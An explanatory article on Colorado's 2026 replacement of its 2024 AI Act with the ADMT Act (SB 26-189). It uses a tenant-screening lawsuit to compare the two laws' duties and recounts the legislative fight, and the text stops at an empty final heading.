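# Colorado's 2026 repeal and replacement of its AI Act (SB 26-189)

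## What did Colorado change in May 2026?

On May 14, 2026, Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189, a law on the software that businesses and other organizations use to help decide who gets a job, a home, a loan, insurance, medical care, a place at school or a public benefit. Officials call it the ADMT Act, after its central term, "automated decision-making technology". It replaces Senate Bill 24-205, the Colorado AI Act of 2024 (the "2024 Act"). According to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), the 2024 Act had made Colorado the first state to pass comprehensive AI regulations. The new law applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027, so a landlord who turns down an applicant from that date may owe her an explanation.

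No one enforced the 2024 Act. Lawmakers delayed its start, and the AI company xAI challenged it in court in April 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). A federal court order of April 27 put enforcement on hold (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Attorney General Phil Weiser also confirmed that he would not enforce the act that summer, while its replacement was not yet in effect, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Nobody can compare the two laws by their results, because the 2024 Act produced no enforcement cases and the ADMT Act has not taken effect.

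Robert Rodriguez, the state senate majority leader, sponsored both the 2024 Act and its replacement. At the May signing, he told reporters that the 2024 Act "was pretty aggressive" and that he was "maybe a little bit ahead of my time" (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

The old and new laws are easy to confuse because of their names and section numbers. Legislators repealed and reenacted part 17 of the Colorado Consumer Protection Act, so old and new provisions share numbers. Section 6-1-1707 gave the attorney general power to write rules under the 2024 Act, but in the new law it deals with liability for discrimination. The Colorado Attorney General's official web page on the subject, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, even uses the name "ADMT Act" for the 2024 bill. A separate 2026 law on chatbots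 is also in part 17, takes effect on the same date, January 1, 2027, and shares a set of draft rules with the ADMT Act. It concerns matters such as age checks and suicide-response protocols, and has little to do with decisions about jobs or housing.

### A score that decides who gets an apartment

An automated decision tool uses data about a person to produce a score, ranking, recommendation or other output that somebody then uses in making a decision about that person. Tenant screening is a common example. When a renter applies for an apartment, software reviews their job and income, criminal record, past tenancies, evictions and credit history. Shelterforce (2025), a housing publication, reported that most landlords, possibly as many as 90 percent, use some technology of this kind. Millions of people undergo such screening each year, according to CFPB (2022), a report on tenant background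 checks by the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

One of them was Mary Louis, a Black woman who applied for an apartment in Massachusetts in the spring of 2021. Fortune (2024) reported that an email told her a "third-party service" had denied her tenancy. That service included an algorithm, sold by SafeRent Solutions, for scoring rental applicants. According to the National Consumer Law Center (2022), a nonprofit on the renters' side of the lawsuit that followed, the score was the only reason for the refusal. SafeRent's calculation counted debts of hers that had nothing to do with renting and left out a housing voucher that would have paid nearly 70 percent of the rent. According to the law firm Cohen Milstein, landlords could not adjust the score or give vouchers any weight in it.

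Louis led a class action against SafeRent, which settled for $2.275 million and agreed to roll back parts of its screening products. A federal judge approved the settlement on November 20, 2024. Because the case settled, the court never made a final ruling on whether the score was discriminatory, and the description of how the score worked comes mainly from Louis's side.

Lawmakers worry first about errors in such tools. A screening file may list a debt that the renter has since paid, or an eviction that belongs to somebody with the same name, and the score will reflect the mistake. Federal agencies have taken enforcement action against companies that screened out tenants based on inaccurate or outdated data, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress.

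An error is hard to dispute if the renter never learns what counted against her. GAO's *Rental Housing* (2025) describes screening as increasingly digital, sometimes with algorithms and AI. According to OrangeSlices AI's *GAO*, an online digest of that report, renters may struggle to understand the basis of an algorithm's decision, and owners may struggle to explain it. Louis got an email that mentioned a third party. Her complaint was about the choice of what to count, not a wrong entry in her file, and a renter can hardly object to such a choice without knowing that somebody made it.

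American discrimination law approaches unequal results in two ways. *Disparate treatment* means treating a person worse because of race, sex or another trait the law protects. At the signing, James Coleman, the president of the state senate and a sponsor of the new law, said he had applied for a job and heard nothing, then applied for the same job two weeks later as "James, not Rashad" and got it. If the employer was reacting to what the name suggested about his race, that was disparate treatment.

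*Disparate impact* occurs when a seemingly neutral rule harms a protected group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it to. Suppose a landlord rejects every applicant with a score under 600, which excludes 20 of 100 white applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants. The impact is unequal even though the landlord applied the same cutoff to everyone and the software never received anyone's race. Where the law allows disparate impact claims, a court can ask whether the landlord had a good enough reason for the rule.

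Louis's lawsuit was a disparate impact case. According to the National Consumer Law Center's *Louis et al v. Saferent Solutions, LLC et al* (2022), the renters alleged that SafeRent gave disproportionately low scores to Black and Hispanic applicants who paid most of their rent with vouchers. In July 2023 the court largely refused to dismiss the claims. Ariel Nelson, one of the center's attorneys, explained that race could affect a score that doesn't include it because gaps in credit history reflect older gaps in wealth, and a formula that relies on credit carries them forward. When many landlords buy the same formula, it can repeat this pattern in more buildings than a single prejudiced landlord owns.

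In a case like this, Colorado's law would treat SafeRent as a *developer*, a business that makes, sells or substantially modifies the tool. The landlord would be a *deployer*, a business or other body that uses the tool in decisions about people. Refusing the lease would be a *consequential decision*, which is roughly a decision about a person's access to something important in one of seven areas of life, including housing. The law separates developers from deployers because they know different things. The company that built the score knows what went into it, while the landlord knows the applicant and makes the decision, so a useful explanation may need information from both.

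### From preventing discrimination to explaining decisions

The 2024 Act gave developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems what the law blog Byte Back (2026) calls a duty of reasonable care to protect people from *algorithmic discrimination*, the act's term for unlawful unequal treatment or impact that an AI system causes. The new law drops that duty and, as the law firm Davis Polk notes, the mandatory risk-management programs and impact assessments (written studies of a system's risks and safeguards). Instead, a deployer must give notice that it uses a covered automated decision-making tool. If the decision goes against the person, the deployer must explain the decision and the tool's part in it within thirty days. On request, it must also tell the person how to correct wrong personal data and, so far as is commercially reasonable, have a human with power to change the decision review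 it. The ADMT Act leaves in place other state and federal laws that prohibit discrimination.

If Louis had applied for an apartment in Denver in 2027, and the score had been more than a trivial factor in the refusal, the enacted text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* would have required the landlord to give notice before using the tool, though a prominent public posting would have been enough. Within thirty days of the refusal, she would also have received a plain-language description of the decision and instructions for finding out the tool's name, its maker, and the types and sources of its data.

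How much such a letter must contain depends on rules the state has been drafting. The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), includes rental examples. A leasing company could describe its decision by writing that it "was unable to approve your application to rent 123 Main Street". It would also have to give the principal reasons, and citing its internal standards or policies would not be enough. If a score was among the reasons, the company would have to disclose it. In one example, a landlord asks for a deposit of two months' rent instead of one because a tool rated the tenant's likelihood of damaging the property at 82 out of 100. The letter would have to give that number and name the data behind it, her rental history and credit score.

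Once she had the letter, Louis could ask for a mistaken eviction record to be corrected, but not the score, since the statute exempts scores, predictions and opinions. Human review looks more useful for her actual complaint, the missing voucher, because the reviewer must consider relevant evidence that is available and may not simply default to the system's output. But the landlord owes her a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", so whether she gets one may depend largely on how generously the attorney general and the courts read those words.

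She still would not learn whether Black applicants as a group score lower than white ones, because the letter would cover only her own application. Finding that out takes data on many applicants, which she does not have, though the developer and the landlord may.

### The attorney general and the calendar

Colorado's attorney general is the state's chief lawyer and heads its Department of Law. He represents the state in court and can sue businesses that break its consumer-protection laws. Only he can enforce the duties in the ADMT Act, so a renter who never gets her letter can complain to his office but cannot sue the landlord under the act. He also writes the act's rules, which are binding regulations that fill in what the legislature left general. The Colorado General Assembly left the details of the letters to him because it expected a bank's explanation to differ from a school's. Before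 he adopts any rules, he must give public notice, take written comments and hold at least one hearing.

The main dates, from the first law to the start of the second:

- May 2024: Polis signs the 2024 Act, with a start in February 2026.
- 2025: Lawmakers move the start to June 30, 2026.
- April 2026: xAI sues over the 2024 Act.
- May 14, 2026: Polis signs the ADMT Act.
- August 11, 2026: The Department of Law files draft rules.
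- October 6, 2026: The department issues a revised draft.
- October 26, 2026: The department holds a public hearing on the rules.
- January 1, 2027: The ADMT Act begins to apply.

The attorney general's office released the revised draft about two weeks after its own deadline of September 23, which left less time for the remaining steps. On the day of the hearing, Crenshaw (2026) wrote in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, that companies would see final rules only shortly before they had to comply. He asked that obligations under the rules begin no sooner than twelve months after publication. The department had kept the January 1 start date and had instead offered, in a cover letter, to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". EPIC, a privacy group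 that wants stronger rules, testified at the hearing. As of early December 2026, no final version had appeared.

The statute takes effect on January 1, 2027, and separately orders the attorney general to adopt rules by the same day. xAI's lawsuit could delay the start, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes. Davis Polk adds the condition that the attorney general finish his rules in time, but the statute contains no such condition. If he is late, landlords and employers will still owe people notices and explanations, with only draft rules to guide them in writing these.

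## What did the 2024 Act require, and what was dropped?

The 2024 Act's central duty required developers and deployers to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. Most of its other requirements were ways to carry out that duty or to prove afterwards that they had done so. In a June document on the rulemaking, the Colorado Attorney General (2026) calls the law the "Anti-Discrimination in AI Act", a name that fits its contents well. The 2026 rewrite removed the duty and nearly everything that supported it.

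On a plain reading, businesses have been subject to the 2024 Act's duties since June 30, 2026, though nobody is enforcing them. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025) set that start date, and the ADMT Act does not repeal and reenact part 17 until January 1, 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), however, wrote that the 2024 Act "will not take effect".

### High-risk systems and substantial factors

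Most of the duties applied only to a "high-risk artificial intelligence system". Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined this as any AI system that, once in use, makes a consequential decision or is a "substantial factor" in making one. The classification depended on how a system was used, so a simple scoring model that helped a landlord choose tenants was high-risk, while a far more powerful language model that wrote the landlord's advertisements was not.

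The 2024 Act defined a consequential decision as one with a "material legal or similarly significant effect" on whether a Colorado resident got something in one of eight areas, or on its cost or terms. The new law keeps seven of these areas, with some changes of wording, and drops legal services. *SB 189* (Rice, 2026), a comparison of the two laws for the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy organization, still lists legal services because it was based on the bill as introduced.

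To be a substantial factor under the 2024 Act, an output had to come from an AI system, assist in making the decision and be "capable of altering" the outcome, a test that was easy to meet. For example, a landlord might get a poor screening score for an applicant but reject her because her income is below the building's fixed minimum. A screening score can alter such decisions, so the tool was arguably high-risk even though the score didn't affect this one. The new law requires the output to actually affect the outcome, so the same landlord might owe her no explanation. However, Davis Polk (2026) observes that the new law is broader in another respect, because a decision need only "relate to" one of the listed areas, while the 2024 Act required a significant effect.

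The 2024 Act also listed everyday technologies that were not high-risk, including calculators, spam filters and AI-enabled video games, unless they made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one. Technologies that did neither were already outside the definition of high-risk, so the list mostly served as reassurance.

### Reasonable care and the work behind it

The act's definition of algorithmic discrimination listed protected traits, including race, sex, age, disability, limited proficiency in English and reproductive health. It excluded the use of AI to test one's own system for discrimination, or to widen an applicant pool to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. The word "unlawful" in the definition seems to have limited businesses' duty to discrimination that other laws already prohibited. If so, the act required businesses to watch for illegal results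 but did not make any new kind of result illegal.

Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from "known or reasonably foreseeable" risks of algorithmic discrimination. For developers, the duty covered only the uses they had intended and contracted for. A deployer could breach the duty without knowing of a risk if a sensible business in its place would have foreseen it. The act did not define reasonable care. Future of Privacy Forum's *Colorado Revises Its AI Act* (2026) likens the standard to negligence, with a court ultimately deciding whether the business had behaved reasonably. SB 26-189 dropped the duty for both developers and deployers.

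Deployers also had to run a risk-management program, a requirement that is not in the new law. They had to set out the principles, procedures and staff they would use to find and reduce the risk of discrimination, and keep the program up to date for as long as they used the system. How thorough it had to be depended on the deployer's size, the system, and the amount and sensitivity of the data. It also depended on published standards such as the AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary guidance from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), or ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organization. One program could cover several systems.

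The 2024 Act required a deployer to complete an impact assessment for each high-risk system, or for a group of comparable systems, and to repeat it at least once a year and within ninety days of a substantial modification. The assessment had to cover the system's purpose, benefits, input data, outputs, performance measures, and monitoring after launch. It also had to analyze whether using the system posed a known or foreseeable risk of discrimination and, if so, describe what the deployer had done about it. Separately, the deployer had to review each system annually to make sure it was not causing discrimination.

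A landlord using a tenant-screening score would therefore have had to examine whether the score disadvantaged Black applicants as a group, which Mary Louis could not determine from her own file. The act did not specify how thorough this examination had to be. It prescribed no statistical test, and the assessment had to contain only what the deployer reasonably knew or could obtain. Louis would not normally have seen the result. The attorney general could demand the assessment, but his copy was exempt from the state's open-records law. The 2026 rewrite dropped the assessments and the annual reviews.

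A landlord can hardly assess a score without help from the company that built it, so the 2024 Act required developers to give deployers documentation. This included summaries of the training data, the system's limitations, how the developer had tested for and reduced discrimination, and whatever else the deployer needed for its impact assessment. The new law requires a shorter set of documentation, covering intended and harmful uses, categories of training data, known limitations, and instructions for use and human review. It drops the items about bias, as well as limitations that a developer could have foreseen but did not know of. It adds one duty, which is to tell deployers about material updates.

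### Public statements and reports to the attorney general

The 2024 Act required developers to publish a statement listing the types of high-risk systems they offered and summarizing how they managed the risk of discrimination. Deployers had to post a similar statement on their websites that also described the information they collected and its sources. The 2026 law dropped both requirements. Renters, journalists and tenants' groups could have used the statements to find out which landlords relied on scoring software before anyone was refused.

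SB 26-189 also dropped the duty to report discrimination. Under the 2024 Act, a deployer that discovered that its system had caused algorithmic discrimination had ninety days to notify the attorney general. A developer had to notify the attorney general and every deployer it knew of, and its duty began earlier, when its own testing showed that the system was "reasonably likely" to have caused discrimination or when a deployer sent it a credible report. If one landlord reported that a score discriminated, the developer could therefore have had to warn the other landlords who had bought it. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) lists the reports among the "important safety and testing requirements" that the legislature removed. Their value would have depended on how willing businesses were to look for discrimination, since the duty applied only once someone had found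 evidence of it.

### Notices, appeals and talking to an AI

Under the 2024 Act, a deployer had to notify people before using a high-risk system in a decision about them. The notice had to describe the system in plain language and give its purpose, the nature of the decision and the deployer's contact details. Where the Colorado Privacy Act gave someone a right to opt out of profiling (automated processing of personal data to evaluate a person), the notice had to mention that right. The deployer had to give the notice directly to the person if it could. The new law replaces these requirements with a brief notice, which can be a public posting. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the opt-out right remains in the Privacy Act.

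If a decision went against a person, the 2024 Act entitled them to the principal reasons, the degree to which the AI system had contributed and how, and the types and sources of the data. Under the new statute, the person must make a follow-up request for the information about the data. The statute does not mention principal reasons, though the August draft rules would require them again. The new statute also adds a thirty-day deadline.

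The 2024 Act also let people correct wrong personal data after an adverse decision. The new law adds an express exception for scores and opinions. Both laws provide for human review. The 2024 Act required it if "technically feasible", unless an appeal would not be in the person's interest, for example because delay might endanger their life. The new law requires it only if "commercially reasonable", so a deployer may be able to refuse because of cost, and fewer people may get a review. Rice rightly counts this as a narrowing. But the 2024 Act did not define human review, so a clerk who glanced at the score and confirmed it might have satisfied the requirement. The new law sets standards for reviewers, including training, that rule this out and should make reviews better.

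The 2024 Act also required any business that offered an AI system intended to interact with consumers, high-risk or not, to make sure they knew they were dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonable person. The ADMT Act has no such rule, but the separate chatbot law restores part of it. According to the official summary, Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), that law requires a disclosure from services that are open to the public and "primarily" simulate human conversation. An automated assistant that only books apartment viewings may not be covered.

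### The protections that businesses lost

The 2024 Act's broadest protection for businesses that did this work was a *rebuttable presumption* of reasonable care, meaning that a court would assume a business had been careful enough unless the other side proved otherwise. If the attorney general had sued a landlord for failing to use reasonable care, the landlord could have earned the presumption by showing the court its risk program, impact assessments, notices and website statement, and its compliance with any rules the attorney general had made. The attorney general might have overturned it with the landlord's own assessments, if they had warned about the treatment of housing vouchers two years in a row and nobody had acted. A landlord that had skipped its assessments could still have argued that it took reasonable care, but without the presumption.

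The drafting was a little circular, because to qualify for the presumption a business had to comply with the whole section of the act that applied to it, including the duty of reasonable care. The sensible reading, which the Future of Privacy Forum adopts, is that meeting the act's specific requirements was enough.

The Act also provided an *affirmative defense*, which lets a defendant win even though it committed the violation. A business had to have discovered and fixed the violation through feedback it had invited, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the system fail) or an internal review. It also had to be following a recognized risk framework in other respects, such as NIST's, though following the framework was never a defense by itself. Suppose a landlord that followed such a framework found in an internal review that, for six months, its refusal letters had left out the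 sources of the data, and it corrected them. If the attorney general sued over those six months, the landlord could have admitted the omission and still won. If the attorney general's investigators had found the problem first, the defense would have failed.

Lawyers would probably have argued about which framework sufficed. For the defense, the act listed the NIST framework "and" ISO/IEC 42001, which seemed to require both, but for the risk-management program it used "or". A business could also rely on another recognized framework with standards at least substantially equivalent to the act's requirements, or on one that the attorney general designated. The business bore the burden of proof. The defense and the presumption applied only in the attorney general's enforcement actions, so a renter suing under discrimination law would not have had to overcome either.

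The rewrite dropped both the presumption and the defense. Losing the presumption matters little, because the duty of reasonable care is gone too. Losing the defense matters more, because it covered every kind of violation, including a faulty notice. Businesses instead get sixty days to correct a violation after the attorney general notifies them, if he thinks a cure is possible. They don't need to have found the problem themselves or followed any framework, so the new arrangement is more lenient toward careless businesses. But the attorney general can withhold the sixty days for knowing or repeated violations, and the cure provision expires on January 1, 2030, while the 2024 defense had no end date.

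Small deployers had an exemption of their own. A business with fewer than fifty full-time-equivalent employees did not need a risk-management program, impact assessments or a website statement, provided that at all times while it used the system:

- it did not train the system on its own data;
- it used the system only for purposes the developer had disclosed;
- any continued learning by the system drew on data from elsewhere;
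- it gave consumers any impact assessment that the developer had supplied, if that covered substantially the same ground as the deployer's own would have.

Oddly, the last condition meant that someone renting from a small landlord might have been able to read an assessment of the screening tool, while someone renting from a large one could not. Small deployers still had to use reasonable care, give notices and explanations, offer appeals, and report to the attorney general.

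The new law has no exemption based on size, and Rice lists this among the safe harbors that businesses lost. The loss is limited because the three requirements that small deployers could skip no longer exist for anyone, and small deployers would have owed notices and appeals under the old law too. The main new duty for a landlord with ten employees is record-keeping, since every deployer must now keep proof of compliance for at least three years.

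The 2024 Act also had exemptions for some regulated industries. Insurers subject to Colorado's own rules on algorithms keep theirs. Banks lose a clause that treated them as compliant if their regulators examined them under equivalent AI rules. Health-care providers and health plans get a much wider exemption, but it doesn't cover decisions about their employees.

| Item | 2024 Act | ADMT Act | Change |
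|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | AI output capable of altering a decision | Output from personal data that actually affects a decision | Narrowed |
| Decisions | Significant effect in eight areas | Relation to one of seven areas; no legal services | Narrowed in areas, looser in threshold |
| Reasonable care | Developers and deployers | None | Dropped |
| Developer's documentation | Included bias testing and foreseeable risks | Uses, data categories, known limits, instructions | Narrowed; update notices added |
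| Risk-management program | Deployers | None | Dropped |
| Impact assessment and annual review | Deployers | None | Dropped |
| Public statements | Developers and deployers | None | Dropped |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within ninety days | None | Dropped |
| Notice before a decision | Detailed, delivered directly where possible | Brief; a posting or link is enough | Narrowed |
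| Explanation of an adverse decision | Reasons, AI's contribution, data and sources | Decision and tool's role; data on request | Narrowed; thirty-day deadline added |
| Correction of data | Any incorrect personal data | Excludes scores, predictions and opinions | Narrowed |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable | Narrowed; standard for reviewers added |
| Notice that one is talking to an AI | Any consumer-facing AI, unless obvious | None; chatbot law covers some services | Dropped here, partly replaced |
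| Presumption of reasonable care | For businesses that met the requirements | None | Dropped |
| Defense for self-corrected violations | With a recognized risk framework | Sixty-day cure period until 2030 | Dropped; cure period added |
| Small-deployer exemption | Under fifty employees, with conditions | None | Dropped |
| Records | Impact assessments, three years | Proof of compliance, three years | Assessment records dropped; general duty added |
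| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only | Kept |
| Other discrimination law | Still applies | Still applies | Kept; rules on dividing fault added |

### Preventing discrimination and answering for it afterwards

Discrimination law mostly imposes liability for harm that has already occurred. The 2024 Act added a duty to prevent harm, which could be breached even if no one had been harmed, just as a building with locked exits can violate the fire code without ever having burned. A landlord could therefore violate either law while complying with the other.

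Under the 2024 Act, the attorney general could have sued a landlord who bought a screening score and never asked how it treated different groups, even if it happened to treat them alike. The Act imposed a duty to take care, and its text did not require that anyone had suffered discrimination. Ordinary discrimination law would provide no case against that landlord. A landlord who assessed the score every year and fixed the problems she found would have had a presumption of reasonable care against the attorney general, even if the tool still rejected far more Black applicants than white ones without a good enough reason. A rejected applicant might still have won a disparate impact claim against her, however good her intentions.

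The 2026 law eliminated the duty to prevent discrimination, kept existing discrimination law in place, and added some rules for dividing fault between developers and deployers. DLA Piper describes the new law as "instead" applying existing discrimination law, but that law would also have applied under the 2024 Act, which expressly preserved other claims and remedies.

The change lowers costs for businesses but also gives them less certainty. The Future of Privacy Forum argues that well-funded, risk-averse companies may prefer detailed instructions because they can follow them and show that they did, while a startup may prefer to spend on growth and risk a lawsuit. It adds that court decisions may become harder to predict without prescribed controls against which to measure "reasonableness". This is a fair concern about evidence, even though the presumption never applied to private lawsuits.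 A landlord's impact assessments could have helped the landlord show that it took a problem seriously, or helped a renter show that it knew and did nothing. The new law does not require these assessments, and a renter who suspects a pattern may have to sue before she can get the data to check for one.

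## Why did businesses and the governor want the 2024 Act changed?

Governor Polis signed the 2024 Act on May 17, 2024, but in an accompanying letter he asked legislators to change it. Business groups had urged him to veto it. Over the next year and a half he, Attorney General Weiser and many companies pressed for a rewrite, but by the end of 2025 the legislature had agreed only to delay the law's effective date.

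### The governor's reservations

Polis, who made his fortune in internet businesses before he entered politics, wrote that he was signing the act "with reservations" and called it a "complex compliance regime", according to *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* in The Sum & Substance, the Colorado Chamber of Commerce's news site. He worried that it would hold back an important industry in the state. He thought a patchwork of state laws would discourage innovation and competition, and he would have preferred one federal law. He wanted companies and others to help "fine tune the provisions" before the act took effect, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024).

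Colorado was meant to go first alongside Connecticut, and Senator Rodriguez had worked with James Maroney, a state senator there, on identical bills. As Colorado's bill neared its final votes, Connecticut's governor announced that he would veto Maroney's. The Polis administration wanted Rodriguez to accept a task force instead, but he went ahead with the bill, which passed the House 41–22 and the Senate 28–7.

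Polis also objected that the act regulated the results of using AI "regardless of intent", as Richards (2024) noted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. Disparate impact claims like Mary Louis's against SafeRent did not depend on intent either, but the act added a duty to look for such results in advance.

On June 13, 2024, Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez published an open letter promising to revise the law before it took effect. They said that Colorado companies had warned them about high costs, lost jobs and trouble raising capital. They proposed to:

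- narrow the definition of AI to the riskiest systems;
- put the duties on developers, and relieve smaller companies that merely used other firms' software;
- replace disclosure in advance with investigations by the attorney general after the fact;
- treat a consumer's right of appeal as a right to complain to the attorney general.

The last proposal would have removed much of what the act offered someone like Louis. She could have reported the rejection to the state, but the landlord would not have had to look at her application again. The 2026 law, however, keeps a right to human review.

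Rodriguez had signed the letter. He still defended his law at a national conference of state legislators that August, while agreeing to explore changes, according to Axios' *Colorado's AI bill in national spotlight* (2024).

### The failed bill of spring 2025

A legislative task force met before the 2025 session, and on April 28 Rodriguez introduced his amendments as SB 25-318. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25-318* (2025), the nonpartisan analysis of the bill's effects on public budgets, lists changes that would have loosened some duties and tightened others. Most of the regulatory requirements would have started in January 2027. Deployers would no longer have had to report discrimination to the attorney general, and developers would have disclosed less. But impact assessments would have had to cover more subjects, including violations of labor law, and the defense for businesses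 that corrected their own violations would have narrowed to cover only inadvertent violations affecting fewer than 1,000 customers.

Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB25-318* (2025) records that none of the nine witnesses at the bill's May 5 Senate committee hearing supported it. Four people from the Colorado Technology Association and one from the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce opposed it, three other industry groups wanted amendments, and the Colorado AFL-CIO, the state's labor federation, was neutral. Less than an hour after the hearing began, Rodriguez himself moved to postpone the bill indefinitely, and the committee voted 5–2 to do so, which killed it.

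Weiser (2025), in *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, asked the committee to delay the 2024 Act by a year if it could not fix the bill. He called the act "problematic", said it had moved through the legislature too quickly, and warned that its duties on deployers would create "a massive enforcement challenge" for his department. His emphasis had changed since 2024, when, according to The Sum & Substance, his office testified that that year's bill might contain too few guardrails.

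Some legislators then tried to delay the start date without making other changes. Representative Brianna Titone, who had helped sponsor the 2024 Act, blocked the attempt with a filibuster, according to Simon's article for business lawyers, *Colorado's AI Act*.

### The special session of August 2025

Polis called legislators back on August 21, mainly to close a $750 million gap in the state budget, and added the AI law to the agenda. Rodriguez warned that a special session was too short for the job. Members introduced four competing bills:

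- **SB 25B-004**, from Rodriguez and Titone, rewrote the act around disclosure and made developers and deployers share liability.
- **HB 25B-1008**, from a bipartisan group, repealed most of the act and relied largely on existing discrimination and consumer-protection laws.
- **SB 25B-008** repealed the whole act and substituted anti-discrimination language that applied to any technology.
- **HB 25B-1009** confined the act to employment and public safety, with delays and exemptions.

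The contest was mainly between HB 25B-1008 and SB 25B-004. In *Inside the Lobbying Blitz Over Colorado's AI Law* (Lima-Strong, 2025), Colorado Sun political reporter Jesse Paul said people at the capitol believed that smaller technology companies, venture capitalists and the governor's office were behind HB 25B-1008. Labor and civil-rights groups supported SB 25B-004, which was Rodriguez's bill. It was the one likely to pass because he controlled the Senate's business as majority leader.

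On the night of Sunday, August 24, consumer groups, unions and some technology companies reached a tentative deal on Rodriguez's bill, but it was falling apart by Monday morning. The deal simplified the disclosures and narrowed the list of consequential decisions. Rodriguez had already dropped a hard-to-meet requirement to list the twenty personal characteristics that most influenced each adverse decision.

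The main dispute was over *joint and several liability*, under which each party responsible for a harm can be made to pay for all of it. Suppose a court found that a landlord and the software company that supplied its tenant scores had together broken the law, and set damages at $500,000. The software company could be made to pay the whole sum, and would then have to recover the landlord's share itself. SB 25B-004 had included "safe harbors", conditions under which a company would escape this liability, but Simon reports that Rodriguez removed them during the Senate debate. He later withdrew the whole liability provision, but too late to save the deal.

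The people involved disagreed about who was to blame. The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that Rodriguez told the Senate that big technology companies "don't like the liability". Those companies said that negotiators had left them out of the talks. The Business Software Alliance, which represents large software firms, said the deal "fell short", according to Alamosa Citizen. Taylor Dolven, Paul's colleague, gave another reason, which was that Rodriguez did not fully know how state agencies were using AI or how his bill would affect them.

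By then many technology companies wanted to delay the 2024 Act without changing it. They had spent more than a year calling the act unworkable, but Paul said they thought SB 25B-004 would be worse. A delay also gave them another legislative session to seek something better.

Rodriguez deleted his rewrite and used the bill to delay the act from February 1 to June 30, 2026. The House passed it 48–14 and the Senate 29–3. The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that nearly all the votes against it came from Democrats who opposed the delay. Titone removed her name from the bill in protest. Polis signed it on August 28.

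### What compliance would have cost

Businesses complained most about the cost of assessing and documenting their systems. Chamber of Progress (2024), a technology industry association, had asked for a veto partly because of "extensive disclosure requirements". Weiser suggested that deployers should have to disclose their use of AI but not conduct "costly" impact assessments. Public schools and colleges worried about the expense too, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *5 takeaways from Colorados 2025 special session* (2025).

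The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, cited an estimate that complying with the act would cost each company about $20,000 in the first year. The figure came from a post by Will Rinehart for the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank that tends to favor light regulation. Rinehart had estimated the hourly costs of complying with a similar California law aimed at larger businesses, so his figure gives only a rough idea of what Colorado's act would have cost, especially for a small firm.

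Legislators had given the courts money for a half-time employee to apply the 2024 Act to the probation division's computer systems. SB 25-318 would have made clear that these systems were not high-risk, which the Legislative Council Staff expected to save $71,834 in the first year and $65,164 in the next. Unlike Rinehart's figure, this forecast came from officials with no stake in the dispute. But it covered only one public body, and fiscal notes don't include estimates of what businesses will pay.

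Many companies already did part of this work. The lawyers Friel, Jacobson and colleagues pointed out in *All Eyes on AI* that the Colorado Privacy Act already required detailed risk assessments of profiling at least once a year, and that these overlapped with the 2024 Act's assessments. A business that already produced them would have paid only for what the 2024 Act added.

Consumer, labor and civil-rights groups wanted to keep the assessments. The *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) Coalition Letter*, whose signatories included the ACLU of Colorado, the Colorado AFL-CIO and Consumer Reports, listed impact assessments among the act's good points. From the groups' point of view, the expense was hard to avoid because applicants like Louis could not do the assessments themselves.

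Businesses also worried about how much a mistake could cost them. Friel and colleagues explained that civil penalties could reach $20,000 per violation, counted separately for each affected consumer. A landlord that failed to send fifty required notices could in theory have faced a $1 million penalty. The attorney general could have sought much less, and a business that found its own error might have had a defense, but a company deciding whether to use a screening tool would have had to consider the maximum.

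### Terms that companies found unclear

The act defined AI as any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. Weiser told the committee that AI and ordinary software "are not easily distinguished", because more and more software includes some AI. An employer might not have known whether the act covered a program that ranked applicants by a statistical formula, and might have had no easy way to find out from the vendor.

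Other phrases caused similar trouble. A consequential decision had to have a "material legal or similarly significant effect", but Friel and colleagues observed that the act did not define this phrase. Refusing someone an apartment plainly qualifies, but offering her the same apartment with a slightly higher deposit might not. In August 2025 TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, asked for a pause so that legislators could make the law clearer. Its letter, *Please Pause and Improve Colorado’s AI Law (SB 24-205)* (2025), cited the state task force's own discussion of unclear definitions.

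This was one of the businesses' better arguments because anyone could check it against the text of the act. The coalition accepted that the definition was broad but saw that as an advantage, since it made the law harder for companies to evade. If the act had covered only advanced AI, a landlord could have switched to a simpler formula that produced the same refusals. Rodriguez had stressed in 2024 that the attorney general could take comments and write rules before the start date. Rules could have settled some of the doubts, such as what a notice must contain, but an agency cannot use them to rewrite a statutory definition.

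### Small firms and start-ups

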